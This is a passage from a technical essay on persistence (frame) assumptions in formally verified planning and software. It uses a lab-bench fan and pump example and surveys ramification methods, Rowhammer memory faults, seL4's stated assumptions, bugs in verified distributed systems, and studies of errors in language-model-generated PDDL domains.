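That acceptance means that no programming error hid a dangerous state, unless the error was in the unverified parser or interface. The check would also have exposed a plan that opened the flask before starting the fan. But the program takes the lists as given. Its correctness theorem covers how it computes their consequences, not whether the engineer left something off.

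Later work has extended this kind of verification to harder planning languages. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) covers actions that take time. The language's rules for these actions are ambiguous enough that people disagree about which plans are correct. The paper formalises one reading and proves a validator correct for it. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers proofs that a problem has no solution. It describes the existing verified validators as correct relative to a semantics of the planning formalism.

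Unsolvability proofs could be attractive for safety because an engineer could set "the flask is open and the fan is off" as the goal and ask for a proof that no plan reaches it. However, such a proof must cover every sequence of actions the model allows, so it may depend on many more persistence claims than a proof about one plan. If the model omits even one effect of any action, the dangerous state could be reachable despite the proof.

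### Two claims out of six

The persistence claims for one plan on one small bench are easy to count by hand. Three actions and three fluents make nine pairs. The engineer listed three of the pairs as effects, and the other six are persistence claims.

| Action | fanOn | pumpOn | flaskOpen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on the fan | becomes true (listed) | stays false | stays false |
| Switch on the pump | **stays true** | becomes true (listed) | stays false |
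| Open the flask | **stays true** | stays true | becomes true (listed) |

A program that computes the states one after another uses all six, but the safety proof needs only the two in bold. Working backwards from the last state shows why. The flask is open there, so the fan has to be on. Opening the flask does not switch the fan on, so the fan must have been on before that step and stayed on through it. The same reasoning applies to the pump. One step earlier, the robot switched on the fan, which is a listed effect, so the search stops.

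With those two claims, the fan is on in every state after the first action, and the specification holds whatever the flask does. At the start the flask is shut, which the engineer gave as an initial fact. Both claims are necessary, because if either is dropped, the fan might be off at the end. The claim that the fan stays on when the flask is opened is true as far as anyone knows, since opening a flask does not affect a motor, but the claim that it stays on when the pump starts is false.

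This proof would still hold if the other four claims were all false. If opening the flask stopped the pump, the model's last state would be wrong about the pump, but the fan would still be running. An auditor with only an hour should therefore check the two claims about the fan.

The Shakey group had a program that worked backwards in nearly this way. Fikes and Nilsson describe how it traced the goal and the preconditions back through the plan to find the facts that must be true after each step for the rest of the plan to succeed. They called each step's set of facts a *kernel*. If we treat the safety specification as part of the goal, the kernel contains only fanOn, both after the robot switches on the fan and after it starts the pump. The proof uses a persistence claim each time a fact passes back through an action that does not mention it, so a program can extract these claims.

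The larger the model, the more persistence claims the proof can leave out. In the warehouse model, where each action leaves 995 fluents unchanged, a 20-step plan involves 19,900 persistence claims. If the safety specification mentions two fluents and the actions have no preconditions, the proof needs at most 40 of them. Preconditions add more, because the proof must also show that each action is possible when its turn comes.

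Lifschitz's theorem assumes far more than the needed claims. Soundness covers every state in which the precondition is true, including states that the plan never enters. In a shorter plan, the robot switches on the fan and opens the flask but leaves the pump alone. This is safe on the real bench. But if the pump were already running, the overloaded circuit might keep the fan from starting, and the fan's operator has no precondition that excludes this. The operator is therefore unsound, and the theorem does not apply to the plan even though the plan works. The engineer can repair the operator by adding the precondition that the pump is off. A proof that assumed only the claims and effects it used would not need the repair.

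The order of the actions matters too. If the robot starts the pump, then the fan, and then opens the flask, the safety proof again needs two persistence claims. The flask has to stay shut when the pump starts, because the fan is still off, and the fan has to keep running when the flask is opened. Both claims are true, so the proof no longer uses the false one. The plan may be no safer, though, because the proof now depends on the listed effect that switching on the fan makes it run, and with the pump already drawing power it might not. An auditor who checked only the persistence claims would miss this possible failure.

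### Inside and outside the vocabulary

An engineer can at least write down the false claim about the fan, because the model has names for the fan's running and for starting the pump. This is possible even when the model omits the cause of the failure, as it omits the shared wiring here.

False claims can be hard to find even when the vocabulary can express every claim. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, gives the example of a large C program. A *pointer* is a variable that refers to a location in memory, and several pointers can refer to the same location. Changing the value there through one pointer changes the value seen through all the others. Every pointer has a name, so the vocabulary covers them all, but it is hard to work out which others a given change will affect. Lin calls listing every effect "difficult if not impossible"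 in complex domains.

Lin's remedy is to state the general rule once and let a program derive the lists. On the bench, the engineer could write a rule that a running pump causes the fan to be off. For the action of starting the pump, Lin's procedure combines the rule with the listed effect and produces two formulas, in which "before" and "after" refer to the action:

after(fanOn) ↔ before(fanOn) ∧ ¬after(pumpOn)

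after(pumpOn) ↔ true

Substituting the second formula into the first makes after(fanOn) false, so the procedure puts fanOn on the pump's delete list. The engineer must also forbid switching on the fan while the pump is running, or the rule will contradict the fan's own effect. The rule would cover any other action that started the pump, including any added later. Somebody still has to know about the circuit, but they only have to remember it once.

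A different problem arises when the model omits something that affects safety. Suppose the extraction duct has a damper, a flap that can block the airflow, and vibration from the pump slowly shakes it shut. The fan keeps running, so every persistence claim about fanOn, pumpOn and flaskOpen is true. When the robot opens the flask, the fumes go into the room even though the specification holds in every state. The problem is that the engineer used fanOn as a stand-in for extraction.

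The proof contains no claim about a variable like this to dispute. It needs a general premise that nothing outside the vocabulary affects the fluents inside it or whether the situation is actually safe. The damper violates this premise by affecting safety, though it doesn't affect the fluents. An unmodelled heater could affect the fluents too. Suppose the circuit can carry the fan and the pump together, but not a heater as well. Starting the pump from the same modelled state, {fanOn}, then stops the fan if the heater is on and leaves it running otherwise.

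The Isabelle version of soundness cannot describe that bench. It defines a state as an assignment of true or false to atoms, and an action as a function that gives at most one next state for each state. If the heater has no atom, the same action in the same state can lead to two different next states, which no such function can represent. The premise that the heater does not matter is therefore part of the definition of an action and is not listed among the theorem's assumptions.

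Lifschitz's original definition seems to allow a broader notion of state. As Abdulaziz and Lammich describe it, Lifschitz took for granted what it means for a state to satisfy a formula and did not require a state to be a list of truth values. A state could then be the complete physical condition of the bench, including the heater. Soundness would require the fan to stay on when the pump starts in all of those conditions, so the heater would be a counterexample to a claim about fanOn. The damper would still go undetected, because Lifschitz's theorem concludes only that the final database is true, and in the damper case it is.

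The engineer can add a fluent, damperOpen, to the vocabulary and change the specification so that an open flask requires both a running fan and an open damper. The model then has twelve pairs, of which nine are persistence claims. The safety proof needs five of these claims, because damperOpen is true at the start and has to stay true through all three actions. One of the new claims is that starting the pump leaves the damper open, and a technician who has heard the duct rattle can now find that claim in the model and reject it.

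## When do unmentioned variables change anyway?

An auditor can reject a persistence claim only after thinking of a way it could fail. The shared circuit is one way, and there are at least four others, which differ in what the engineer would have to add to the model to catch them.

### How persistence claims fail

The engineer only has to correct the effects the model lists for one action to account for the pump's indirect effect on the fan. That correction isn't possible for an outside event, such as the colleague switching off the fan at the wall, because no action in the plan causes the change.

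Two actions performed at the same time can change a variable that neither changes alone. Suppose an electrician rewires the bench so that the circuit can carry every device, and a second robot arm joins the first. Electric motors draw a surge of current as they start. If one arm starts the pump at the same instant as the other starts a stirrer, the combined surge trips the breaker and the fan stops. Trials of each action alone would have shown that the fan keeps running. To rule this out, the engineer needs claims about pairs of actions. The 100 actions in the warehouse model form 4,950 pairs, which with 1,000 fluents makes nearly five million cases, and combinations of three actions would add more.

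Some fluents change gradually even when no one acts. As the solvent warms over an afternoon, for example, its vapour may slowly push the stopper out of the flask. A STRIPS plan specifies the order of actions but not the time between them, so the modelled state after the pump starts is the same whether the robot continues a second later or the next morning. The claim that the flask stays shut is reasonable if the robot waits a second, but doubtful if it waits overnight.

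The remaining kind of failure occurs only in conditions that the modeller did not foresee. For example, the modeller may see no way for opening a flask to affect a motor, but the room may have a vapour detector that cuts the power to nearby motors because a spark could ignite the solvent. On a hot day, enough solvent evaporates to trigger the detector, so opening the flask stops the fan when the robot needs it most. A hundred successful trials in winter would not have revealed the problem, because too little solvent evaporates on a cool day.

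These categories overlap. The detector, like the circuit, produces its effect indirectly, through a chain of causes. The practical difference is that one trial would expose the overloaded circuit, because it stops the fan every time.

### Building a constraint into the axioms

Engineers often know a constraint (for example, the fan and the pump cannot both run) without having worked out which actions it affects. Adding it to finished successor-state axioms can make the theory inconsistent. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) gives a procedure that builds such constraints into the axioms instead.

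McIlraith's example is the water supply of a power plant, where a pump fills a header that feeds the boiler. One constraint is that if the power supply and the pump are working normally and the pump is on, water enters the header. When someone turns on the pump, the theory should imply that water flows. But the constraint would also hold if the power supply or the pump broke at that moment. As in the Yale shooting problem, minimising change alone does not determine which of these outcomes occurs.

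McIlraith resolves the tie by reading the implication arrow as running from cause to effect. A constraint can then change only the fluent on the right of its arrow, which here is the flow of water. For the bench, the engineer could write:

pumpOn(s) → ¬fanOn(s)

The procedure sorts the fluents into layers, so that each one depends only on actions and on fluents in lower layers. Here pumpOn goes below fanOn. The procedure then collects everything that can stop the fan, directly or indirectly:

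a = switchOffFan ∨ pumpOn(do(a, s)) → ¬fanOn(do(a, s))

Next comes the completeness assumption, which now covers indirect causes as well as direct ones. It licenses an explanation closure axiom:

fanOn(s) ∧ ¬fanOn(do(a, s)) → a = switchOffFan ∨ pumpOn(do(a, s))

Combining these formulas with the effect axiom for switching on the fan gives an intermediate successor-state axiom:

fanOn(do(a, s)) ↔ a = switchOnFan ∨ (fanOn(s) ∧ a ≠ switchOffFan ∧ ¬pumpOn(do(a, s)))

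The right-hand side still mentions the situation after the action, so the last step replaces pumpOn(do(a, s)) using the pump's own axiom. If the robot has no action for switching the pump off, the pump is on after an action exactly when the action switched it on or it was already running. The result is:

fanOn(do(a, s)) ↔ a = switchOnFan ∨ (fanOn(s) ∧ a ≠ switchOffFan ∧ a ≠ switchOnPump ∧ ¬pumpOn(s))

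Substituting switchOnPump for *a* makes the right-hand side false, so the fan is off after the pump starts. The verifier now rejects the dangerous plan, although the engineer never listed the fan among the pump's effects.

As with Lin's causal rule, the engineer must also forbid switching on the fan while the pump is running, or the constraint will contradict the fan's effect axiom. In *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis*, McIlraith (1997) states the general condition that if an action is possible, it must never make a fluent both true and false.

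The procedure's result also depends on how the engineer writes the constraint. The three versions below are logically equivalent, but they give different results for starting the pump while the fan is running.

| Constraint as written | Result of starting the pump while the fan runs |
|---|---|
| pumpOn → ¬fanOn | The pump starts and the fan stops |
| fanOn → ¬pumpOn | A contradiction, unless the engineer declares the action impossible |
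| ¬(fanOn ∧ pumpOn) | The action is impossible |

The last version is probably the most natural way to write "not both". McIlraith's power plant has a constraint of this form, that the pump and manual filling are never both on. The procedure turns it into preconditions, so an operator can start either one only while the other is off. McIlraith offers rules of thumb for deciding which constraints to treat as causes and which as preconditions, but no provably correct method.

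On the bench, the precondition would make the verifier reject the plan, but the precondition would be false, because nothing prevents the robot from pressing the pump's switch while the fan is running. A false precondition could make a different proof misleading. Suppose the flask is already open and the fan is on, and the engineer wants to know whether starting the pump could cause danger. In the model, the robot cannot start the pump, so the verifier never examines the state in which the fan has stopped. The verifier's answer is safe to use only if the robot's control software enforces the precondition.

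The bench might also be wired so that whichever motor starts second stops the other. The engineer would then need arrows in both directions, so each fluent would depend on the other and the two could not be sorted into layers. McIlraith's procedure does not cover such loops, so the engineer would have to list the two effects by hand.

Even where it applies, the procedure works only if the engineer has listed every relevant constraint. If a heater shares the circuit and no constraint covers it, the explanation closure axiom is false, with or without the procedure. McIlraith acknowledges that this completeness assumption may not hold in every domain but considers it reasonable for industrial equipment with a fixed number of components in a controlled environment. The laboratory bench no longer meets those conditions once somebody plugs in a heater, because that adds a component.

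McIlraith also proves that, given a consistency condition, the compiled axioms agree with a version of circumscription that minimises changes layer by layer, starting from the bottom. This result makes the informal assumption precise, but it is not evidence that the list of constraints is complete, because minimising change already assumes that nothing happens without a listed cause.

The procedure does not deal with the other kinds of failure either. McIlraith's language cannot represent time or simultaneous actions, so it cannot describe the loosening stopper or the combined surge. It can describe some outside events, because McIlraith counts nature as a possible agent. The power plant model, for example, includes actions for a power failure and for the pump burning out. But a proof about the robot's three actions in sequence does not cover the case where the colleague acts between two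 of them.

### Memory that changes without a write

The same premise supports proofs about real software. To reason about a program that uses memory, a verifier needs a rule for what happens when the program writes a value *v* at address *i*. If *m* stands for the contents of memory before the write, the usual rule is:

read(write(m, i, v), j) = v if j = i, and read(m, j) otherwise

The "otherwise" clause is an inertia default with addresses in place of fluents. Writing to one address leaves every other address unchanged, out of billions in a modern computer. Programmers normally assume this rule when they declare which parts of memory a routine may alter.

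Main memory chips, known as DRAM, store each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so a bit keeps its value only because the hardware repeatedly restores the charge. The standard for DDR3, the type of memory common in the early 2010s, requires this at least every 64 milliseconds.

*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that data in memory can change even when no program writes to it. When a program repeatedly opens one row of cells, nearby rows leak charge faster, and some of their cells lose their data before the next refresh. Kim and colleagues found this effect, now known as Rowhammer, in 110 of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers, including all those made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 accesses could cause an error. A program with no special privileges could corrupt other programs' data just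 by reading its own. As Kim and colleagues point out, this violates both the rule that a read changes nothing and the rule that a write changes only its own address.

Rowhammer combines decay with a condition that programmers had not foreseen. A single read changes no other bit, though it may let a little extra charge leak from a nearby cell. The state in a program proof contains only bits, so it doesn't reflect this loss until a bit flips. A persistence claim can therefore hold for each access but fail after 139,000 accesses in quick succession. Whether it holds can also depend on hardware not mentioned in the program. Over two tests of the same memory module, Kim and colleagues counted 59 flips with an AMD processor and between 16,117 and 22,871 with three Intel processors, which accessed the memory about twice as fast.

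Manufacturers responded by building defences into the chips, designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) got past the defences in DDR5, a newer generation of memory, and flipped bits on all 15 devices they tested. On one production computer with default settings, they gained full administrative control in as little as 109 seconds. SecurityWeek reports that all 15 devices came from SK Hynix, so the result does not establish how other manufacturers' memory would fare.

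The number of bit flips found in graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory, depends heavily on the test. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight flips across four sections of memory on an NVIDIA A6000, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then used a more intensive technique on four models, with error correction switched off, and found between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. On the A6000, which both teams tested, the rate rose from 16 flips per gigabyte to 114,488. The improved technique accounts for most or all of that rise, so finding no flips on the A100 and RTX 3080 in the earlier test is only weak evidence that their memory is sound.

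NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence. The hardware stores extra bits so it can repair one wrong bit in a block of data and detect two. Across the four GPUs, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips, which it can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which could corrupt data silently. With error correction on, their A6000 had about one unrepairable error an hour, and they showed that an attacker could still gain privileges on the system.

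A verifier could try the weaker rule that other addresses keep their values if no nearby row has been opened more than *N* times since the last refresh, but a reliable *N* is hard to find. *DiscoRD* (2026) measured the thresholds of hundreds of thousands of rows millions of times, across 212 DDR4 chips. It showed that several bits may still flip if an engineer measures the lowest threshold once and applies it to every row.

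### What the seL4 proofs assume

The developers of seL4 state premises of this kind with unusual care. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart. The developers used Isabelle/HOL to prove that its C code meets a formal specification, and they publish a list of the proof's assumptions.

A network card or disk controller can often copy data into memory without going through the processor, a technique called direct memory access (DMA). According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly, so in practice DMA devices must be either absent or well behaved. Like the colleague at the wall switch, a misbehaving device could make a change that the proof doesn't account for, overwriting the kernel even though every line of the kernel's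 C code is correct.

Because of this assumption, developers who build a system on seL4 have to verify the driver for any DMA device if they want the kernel's guarantees to apply to their system. An ordinary device driver runs as a separate program and cannot break the kernel's security, but a driver for a DMA device can. *Formally Verified Isolation of DMA* (2022) presents a general model of DMA controllers, with machine-checked theorems about the conditions under which a controller is isolated, and applies the model to a USB device. Developers can use those conditions as a specification for the driver, which turns part of the assumption into something they can prove.

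The list also includes the assumption that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. The developers give the example of a cosmic ray that randomly changes memory, after which the proof's predictions no longer apply. Rowhammer violates the same assumption.

In their account of virtual memory, the kernel developers acknowledge an assumption much like Reiter's completeness assumption. Their proof relies on memory behaving in a standard way while the kernel runs, which they justify by proving certain conditions about the kernel. But they say the machine-checked proof does not force them to list every necessary condition, so readers have to trust that they did.

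One of the stated assumptions later proved too strong. The proof had treated every block of addresses available to a user program as ordinary memory, but some addresses belong to device registers, which may not keep the last value written to them. A register that reports a temperature, for example, changes by itself. CSIRO's *Introducing Device Untyped Memory in seL4* (2016) explains that a trusted set-up program could in theory have misconfigured device registers as memory and, in the worst case, crashed the verified kernel. The developers added device memory to the model as a separate category and changed the code to match. They then proved that the kernel never accesses device memory, whatever the set-up program does. Because the old assumption was explicit, they could identify what had to change.

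### Bugs in three verified systems

A list of assumptions does not show which ones fail in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for failures in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In each prototype, several computers cooperate to keep shared data consistent. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

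| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication with clients or other servers | 5 | The server assumes that one call will return a whole request |
| Disk operations | 3 | A crash leaves a half-written log entry, and the server cannot restart |
| Resource limits | 3 | A message is too large for the receiver's buffer |
| Specification | 2 | A test meant to catch inconsistent data can never fail |
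| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The first three rows describe the *shim layer*, mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. So 11 of the 16 bugs lay in assumptions about the program's environment, and five had other causes. (Fonseca and colleagues attribute all 16 to false assumptions, but they use the term broadly enough to include the assumption that the verification tools work.)

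Only a few of the 11 seem to be failures of persistence. In the clearest case, a Chapar client stored the value "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". The network delivered the packet containing the first update twice, and a server applied the update again when the duplicate arrived. The value went back to "NA" although no client had asked for that. In another Chapar bug, a failed attempt to send an oversized message left part of it in a software library's buffer, and that part could later be sent joined to a different message. The developers had assumed that a failed send had no lasting effect.

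In most of the other shim-layer bugs, an operation did less than the verified code required, such as a read that returned half a request or a disk write that a crash cut short. These bugs are closer to the qualification problem, and an engineer who checked only for unlisted changes would have missed them.

The proofs appear to have protected the parts they covered. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs and found none. In four unverified systems, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in a year. Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users. They also built tests, aimed mainly at the boundary between verified and unverified code, that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

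A more recent example is the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, which describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. This exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the proof assistant and programming language the library was written in.

### How often does this happen?

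These cases show that real proofs can rest on false persistence claims, but they don't give a general failure rate. Fonseca and colleagues studied three systems, concentrated on source code and specifications, and excluded bugs in the operating system and hardware, so the proportion 11 out of 16 applies only to what they examined. It can't be used to estimate how many of a proof's assumptions are likely to be false, because nobody counted the assumptions that held.

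Researchers have tested Rowhammer much more, but its measured frequency varies widely. Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, list earlier studies in which between 18% and 100% of devices were affected. To measure how often it occurs outside the laboratory, they distributed thousands of USB drives containing automated tests and received 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. Bits flipped in 126 of the result sets (12.5%) and on 93 of the computers (11.3%).

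Even this is not the rate for computers in general. The participants were volunteers, many of whom Heckel and colleagues recruited at conferences. In 553 of the 1,006 result sets, the tools could not determine how addresses map to the memory chips, and most of the tests required this mapping. Flips occurred in 27.8% of the other 453 sets. Heckel and colleagues also think current tools may underestimate how vulnerable DDR5 is.

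All these percentages count devices on which someone can deliberately cause a flip. An engineer verifying a plan instead needs to know how likely a particular bit is to change while the plan runs. That chance may be tiny if nobody is attacking the machine. During an attack, it depends heavily on the attacker's technique. On the A6000, a better technique raised the number of flips about 7,000-fold in little more than a year.

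## Do planning models written by AI get unlisted effects right?

Writing operators by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have language models write them from a plain description. A language model might include effects that an engineer would miss, since its training text covers a great deal about circuit breakers and solvent fumes. It might also omit obvious ones. Every effect that either one leaves out becomes a false persistence claim.

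Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a PDDL file describing the bench, and the pump operator in that file has an empty delete list. The file still parses, and a planner and a verified validator accept it just as they would accept the engineer's own version.

### Omissions that make plans easier

An omission from the add list is usually easy to notice. If the operator for starting the pump lacks pumpOn, no plan can reach a goal that needs the pump, and the planner reports failure. An omission from the delete list, however, makes more plans appear to work.

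In plain STRIPS, preconditions and goals can only require facts to be true. If an action's delete list is missing an entry, the computed states still contain every fact they should, and sometimes extra ones. Extra facts can't block an action or a goal, so any plan that works in the correct model also works in the faulty one. Testing the faulty model with correct plans can therefore never expose the missing entry.

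*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) includes a test of this kind. The researchers run known correct plans on a generated *domain*, the PDDL file that defines the fluents and operators. If the validator VAL finds a problem, they give its output to the language model and ask it to revise the domain. Since the domain must be in typed STRIPS, this check can catch a missing add effect or an unnecessary precondition, but not a missing delete effect.

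The tests can catch the pump's missing effect only if they include a plan that ought to fail, such as the dangerous plan for the bench. Only someone who knows about the circuit or has seen the fan stop can supply that test.

A missing add effect can also go unnoticed if the fact is harmful and no goal requires it. For example, if the pump's vibration shook the flask open but the operator's add list omitted flaskOpen, the danger would not appear in the model.

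### What generated models leave out

For *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 103 PDDL domains and had computer science graduates describe each one in ordinary language. The descriptions explained the fluents and actions but deliberately omitted the preconditions and effects, which the language model had to infer. Hu and colleagues then manually checked the 101 domains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote after seeing two examples.

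| Result | Domains |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24 |
| Syntax error | 12 |
| Semantic error | 65 |

Of the 89 domains that passed the syntax check, 65 had semantic errors. Most of the errors came from leaving out essential preconditions or effects. Some of the 65 may be usable, because one error category covers superficial differences that don't change the meaning.

Hu and colleagues also gave language models the parser's error messages and up to three chances to correct their work. With DeepSeek-R1, the best performer, the share of domains that ran rose from 72.3% to 89.1%, and the F1 score for effects rose from 58.8 to 67.3. F1 combines precision, the share of listed effects that are correct, with recall, the share of correct effects that are listed, and a perfect score is 100. The averages appear to count a domain that does not run as zero. If so, the score among domains that ran fell from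 about 81 to 76, and the error messages made more domains run without making their effects more accurate.

Asking a language model to check the result didn't help much. The model correctly judged whether a domain contained a semantic error only 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.

Researchers have found the same kind of error when generated domains are used. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) reviews 27 errors that remained after a system based on OpenAI's o3-mini had tried to fix them. About a third were syntax or type errors, which the planner reports clearly. Most errors in simulation came from missing or wrong preconditions or effects, and many of these did not appear until later in execution.

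A high success rate may not cover omitted side effects. *UniDomain* (2025) reports that automatic refinement corrected every failure in learning a domain from robot demonstrations. The failures it lists are syntax errors, missing operators, contradictory conditions and invalid test problems. An operator that omits a side effect fits none of these categories, so it could have gone unnoticed.

Language models have improved a lot since then, but the planning models they write can still run without accurately describing the task. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to write stochastic games, in which several players act and outcomes can be random, instead of PDDL. In nine simple games with known rules, 134 of 135 generated models passed a mechanical check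 of their states, actions and probabilities, but only 28 exactly matched the reference. Most errors were additions. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bid amounts that the description explicitly ruled out.

Omissions were more common in open-ended situations, which are closer to the case of an engineer describing a bench. Four of the five language models included 21% to 38% of the expected structure, though 77% to 86% of what they wrote was justified. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest coverage, 21%, even though all 27 of the planning models it wrote passed the mechanical check. Claude Opus 5 covered 72%, but only 45% of what it wrote was justified.

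These percentages count missing structure of every kind, not only forgotten effects. Djaffal and colleagues also note that a situation can have several reasonable models, and their comparison penalises some legitimate differences in detail.

### Repairing a damaged domain

Finding an omission in an existing domain may be easier than writing the whole domain correctly. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested this in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, using 12 planning-competition domains that earlier researchers had damaged by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. Each domain came with some test plans that should work and others that should fail at a particular step.

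Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher compared language models with a symbolic program that looks for the smallest set of edits that passes every test. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well the proposed edits match those that would undo the damage.

| Method | F1 | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | .49 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.2, given only the domain | .87 | .82 |
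| DeepSeek V4 Pro, given the domain and the tests | .82 | .92 |

The symbolic program passes every test by design, but many different edits can satisfy the same tests, and it often chooses the wrong ones. A domain can therefore pass all its tests and still contain false persistence claims. The language models matched the correct repairs more closely because they could use the names. For example, an action called "unlock" should presumably leave a door unlocked. But the models did not reliably pass the tests. On a domain called Thoughtful, the pass rate was only .06 in both settings shown here.

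Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher do not report missing effects separately from other flaws, so .87 does not measure how well language models find forgotten effects. Randomly introduced errors are also probably easier to spot than an engineer's real omissions. If someone deletes the effect that the robot's hand is no longer empty after picking up a block, the error is obvious from the names. But nothing in the names switchOnPump and fanOn suggests that switching on the pump stops the fan. The original domains are public, so the language models may also have seen them in training.

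But performance is improving quickly. With default settings and no tests supplied, the best 2025 language model in the comparison scored .53 and the best 2026 model scored .85. The 2026 models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and stronger closed models may do better.

### Learning effects by acting

A system that can try actions has evidence that isn't in any description. In *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes preconditions and effects, a planner uses them to find a plan, and the system carries out the plan. If an action fails, the language model guesses why and revises the operators.

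In ALFRED, a simulated household, the resulting operators had an F1 score of 91, compared with 76 for operators that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in one attempt. The system completed 74% of the tasks, while the one-attempt operators completed none. It also learned the operators for stacking blocks with a real robot arm without errors, after an average of 9.3 actions.

Zhu and colleagues simplified some of the conditions. They disabled enemy movement in one game so that they could use a symbolic planner. Removing these exogenous events made the static-world assumption true, so the result does not show that the system could learn in a room where a colleague might switch off the fan.

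The system also stops learning once a plan reaches its goal. If the goal is to have the pump running and the flask open, the dangerous plan succeeds on the first attempt. The language model might detect from the observations that the fan had stopped, but no failure would prompt it to check for a missing effect. *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025) has a similar limitation, because it describes asking a language model about missing effects after a skill has failed.

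Even if the language model proposes a rare effect, the system may later drop it. Zhu and colleagues store a probability for each proposed effect and use it to decide whether to include the effect in the next version of the domain. The probability falls by a fifth in each round in which the language model does not propose the effect again. An effect that starts at probability 1 and is never proposed again falls to about 11% after ten rounds. This helps discard mistakes, but it would also discard a correct observation that the vapour detector had once cut the power on a hot day.

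### Predicting states without operators

Some systems have the language model work out the next state instead of using operators. This removes the inertia default from the program, so the language model has to reproduce every unchanged fact at every step.

In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) give a language model the current state, one action and a description of the domain, and ask for the new state of every object. They repeat this for each action in the sequence. In one warehouse domain, GPT-4o answered 90.7% of questions about effects correctly with this method, up from 79.1% when asked directly.

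Wu and Liu relate the remaining errors to three old problems. They connect the first group of errors with the frame problem, because an action changed the state of an unrelated object or failed to change a related one. In the second group, the language model missed an indirect effect. After the robot moved a block off another block and onto the table, for instance, the model might not record that the lower block was now clear. They connect the third group with the qualification problem, because the model overlooked that an action's preconditions were satisfied or invented extra preconditions. Wu and Liu do not count how often each error occurred, and they used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old.

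Rare copying errors add up over a plan. If a state contains 100 facts and the plan has 19 steps, the language model must get 1,900 facts right. Even if it gets each one right 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,900 are right is only about 15%. A STRIPS program makes no copying errors, but it also copies any false facts in the state.

Training on recorded transitions helps language models predict the next state. In *From Word to World* (2025), models trained this way reached 99% accuracy in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and 98% in a text-based science laboratory. Models still seem to have difficulty working out which events cause which others. *World Agent* (2026) tested eight language models on keeping an unfolding world consistent, and all eight did worst at checking causal relations.

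### Frame axioms learned from mistakes

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system that learns written persistence claims as it acts. A language model predicts the result of an action. The system then carries out the action, breaks the prediction and the actual observation into simple facts, and compares them. If they differ, the language model looks for predicted changes that did not happen and writes a general rule to prevent the same mistake, such as "Examining an object does not move it."

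The system adds these rules to later prompts under the heading "Frame Axioms and Persistence Rules", with an instruction not to predict any change the rules exclude. It also retrieves records of what happened after similar actions. The table gives the percentage of predictions, made with the language model Gemma-4-26B, that exactly matched the actual text.

| Information added to the prompt | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
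|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Persistence rules | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Records of similar actions | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Both | 52.9 | 51.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the records. Adding the rules to the records helped all three language models Zhang and colleagues tested, but the gain ranged from 0.1 to 16.9 percentage points.

An auditor can dispute these rules one at a time, as with handwritten frame axioms, but a rule can also keep the language model from predicting a change that really happens. Suppose the language model predicts that starting a stirrer will stop the fan, and the fan keeps running because the stirrer is on another circuit. The system might then write "Starting one device does not stop another." This wording would fit the instructions from Zhang and colleagues, who ask for rules that apply beyond one object. Later, the language model might otherwise have correctly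 predicted that starting the pump will stop the fan, but the rule would prevent that prediction.

A bad rule can also last a long time. Each rule starts with a score of 1 and stays in the prompt while its score is above zero. Each contradicting observation lowers the score by 1 divided by the number of stored rules. With 40 rules, it would take 40 contradictions to remove a bad one, and more if supporting observations had raised its score. The system cannot add a rule that the pump stops the fan, because Zhang and colleagues allow only rules about what stays the same. A stored record of the fan stopping might still correct the prediction if the system retrieved it.

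Zhang and colleagues do not measure how often the rules suppress real changes. The higher accuracy suggests that the rules prevented more errors than they caused in these two environments. For a safety proof, though, the kind of error also matters. The robot may reject a good plan if it wrongly predicts that the fan will stop, but the room may fill with fumes if it wrongly predicts that the fan will keep running.

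### When a few observations are enough

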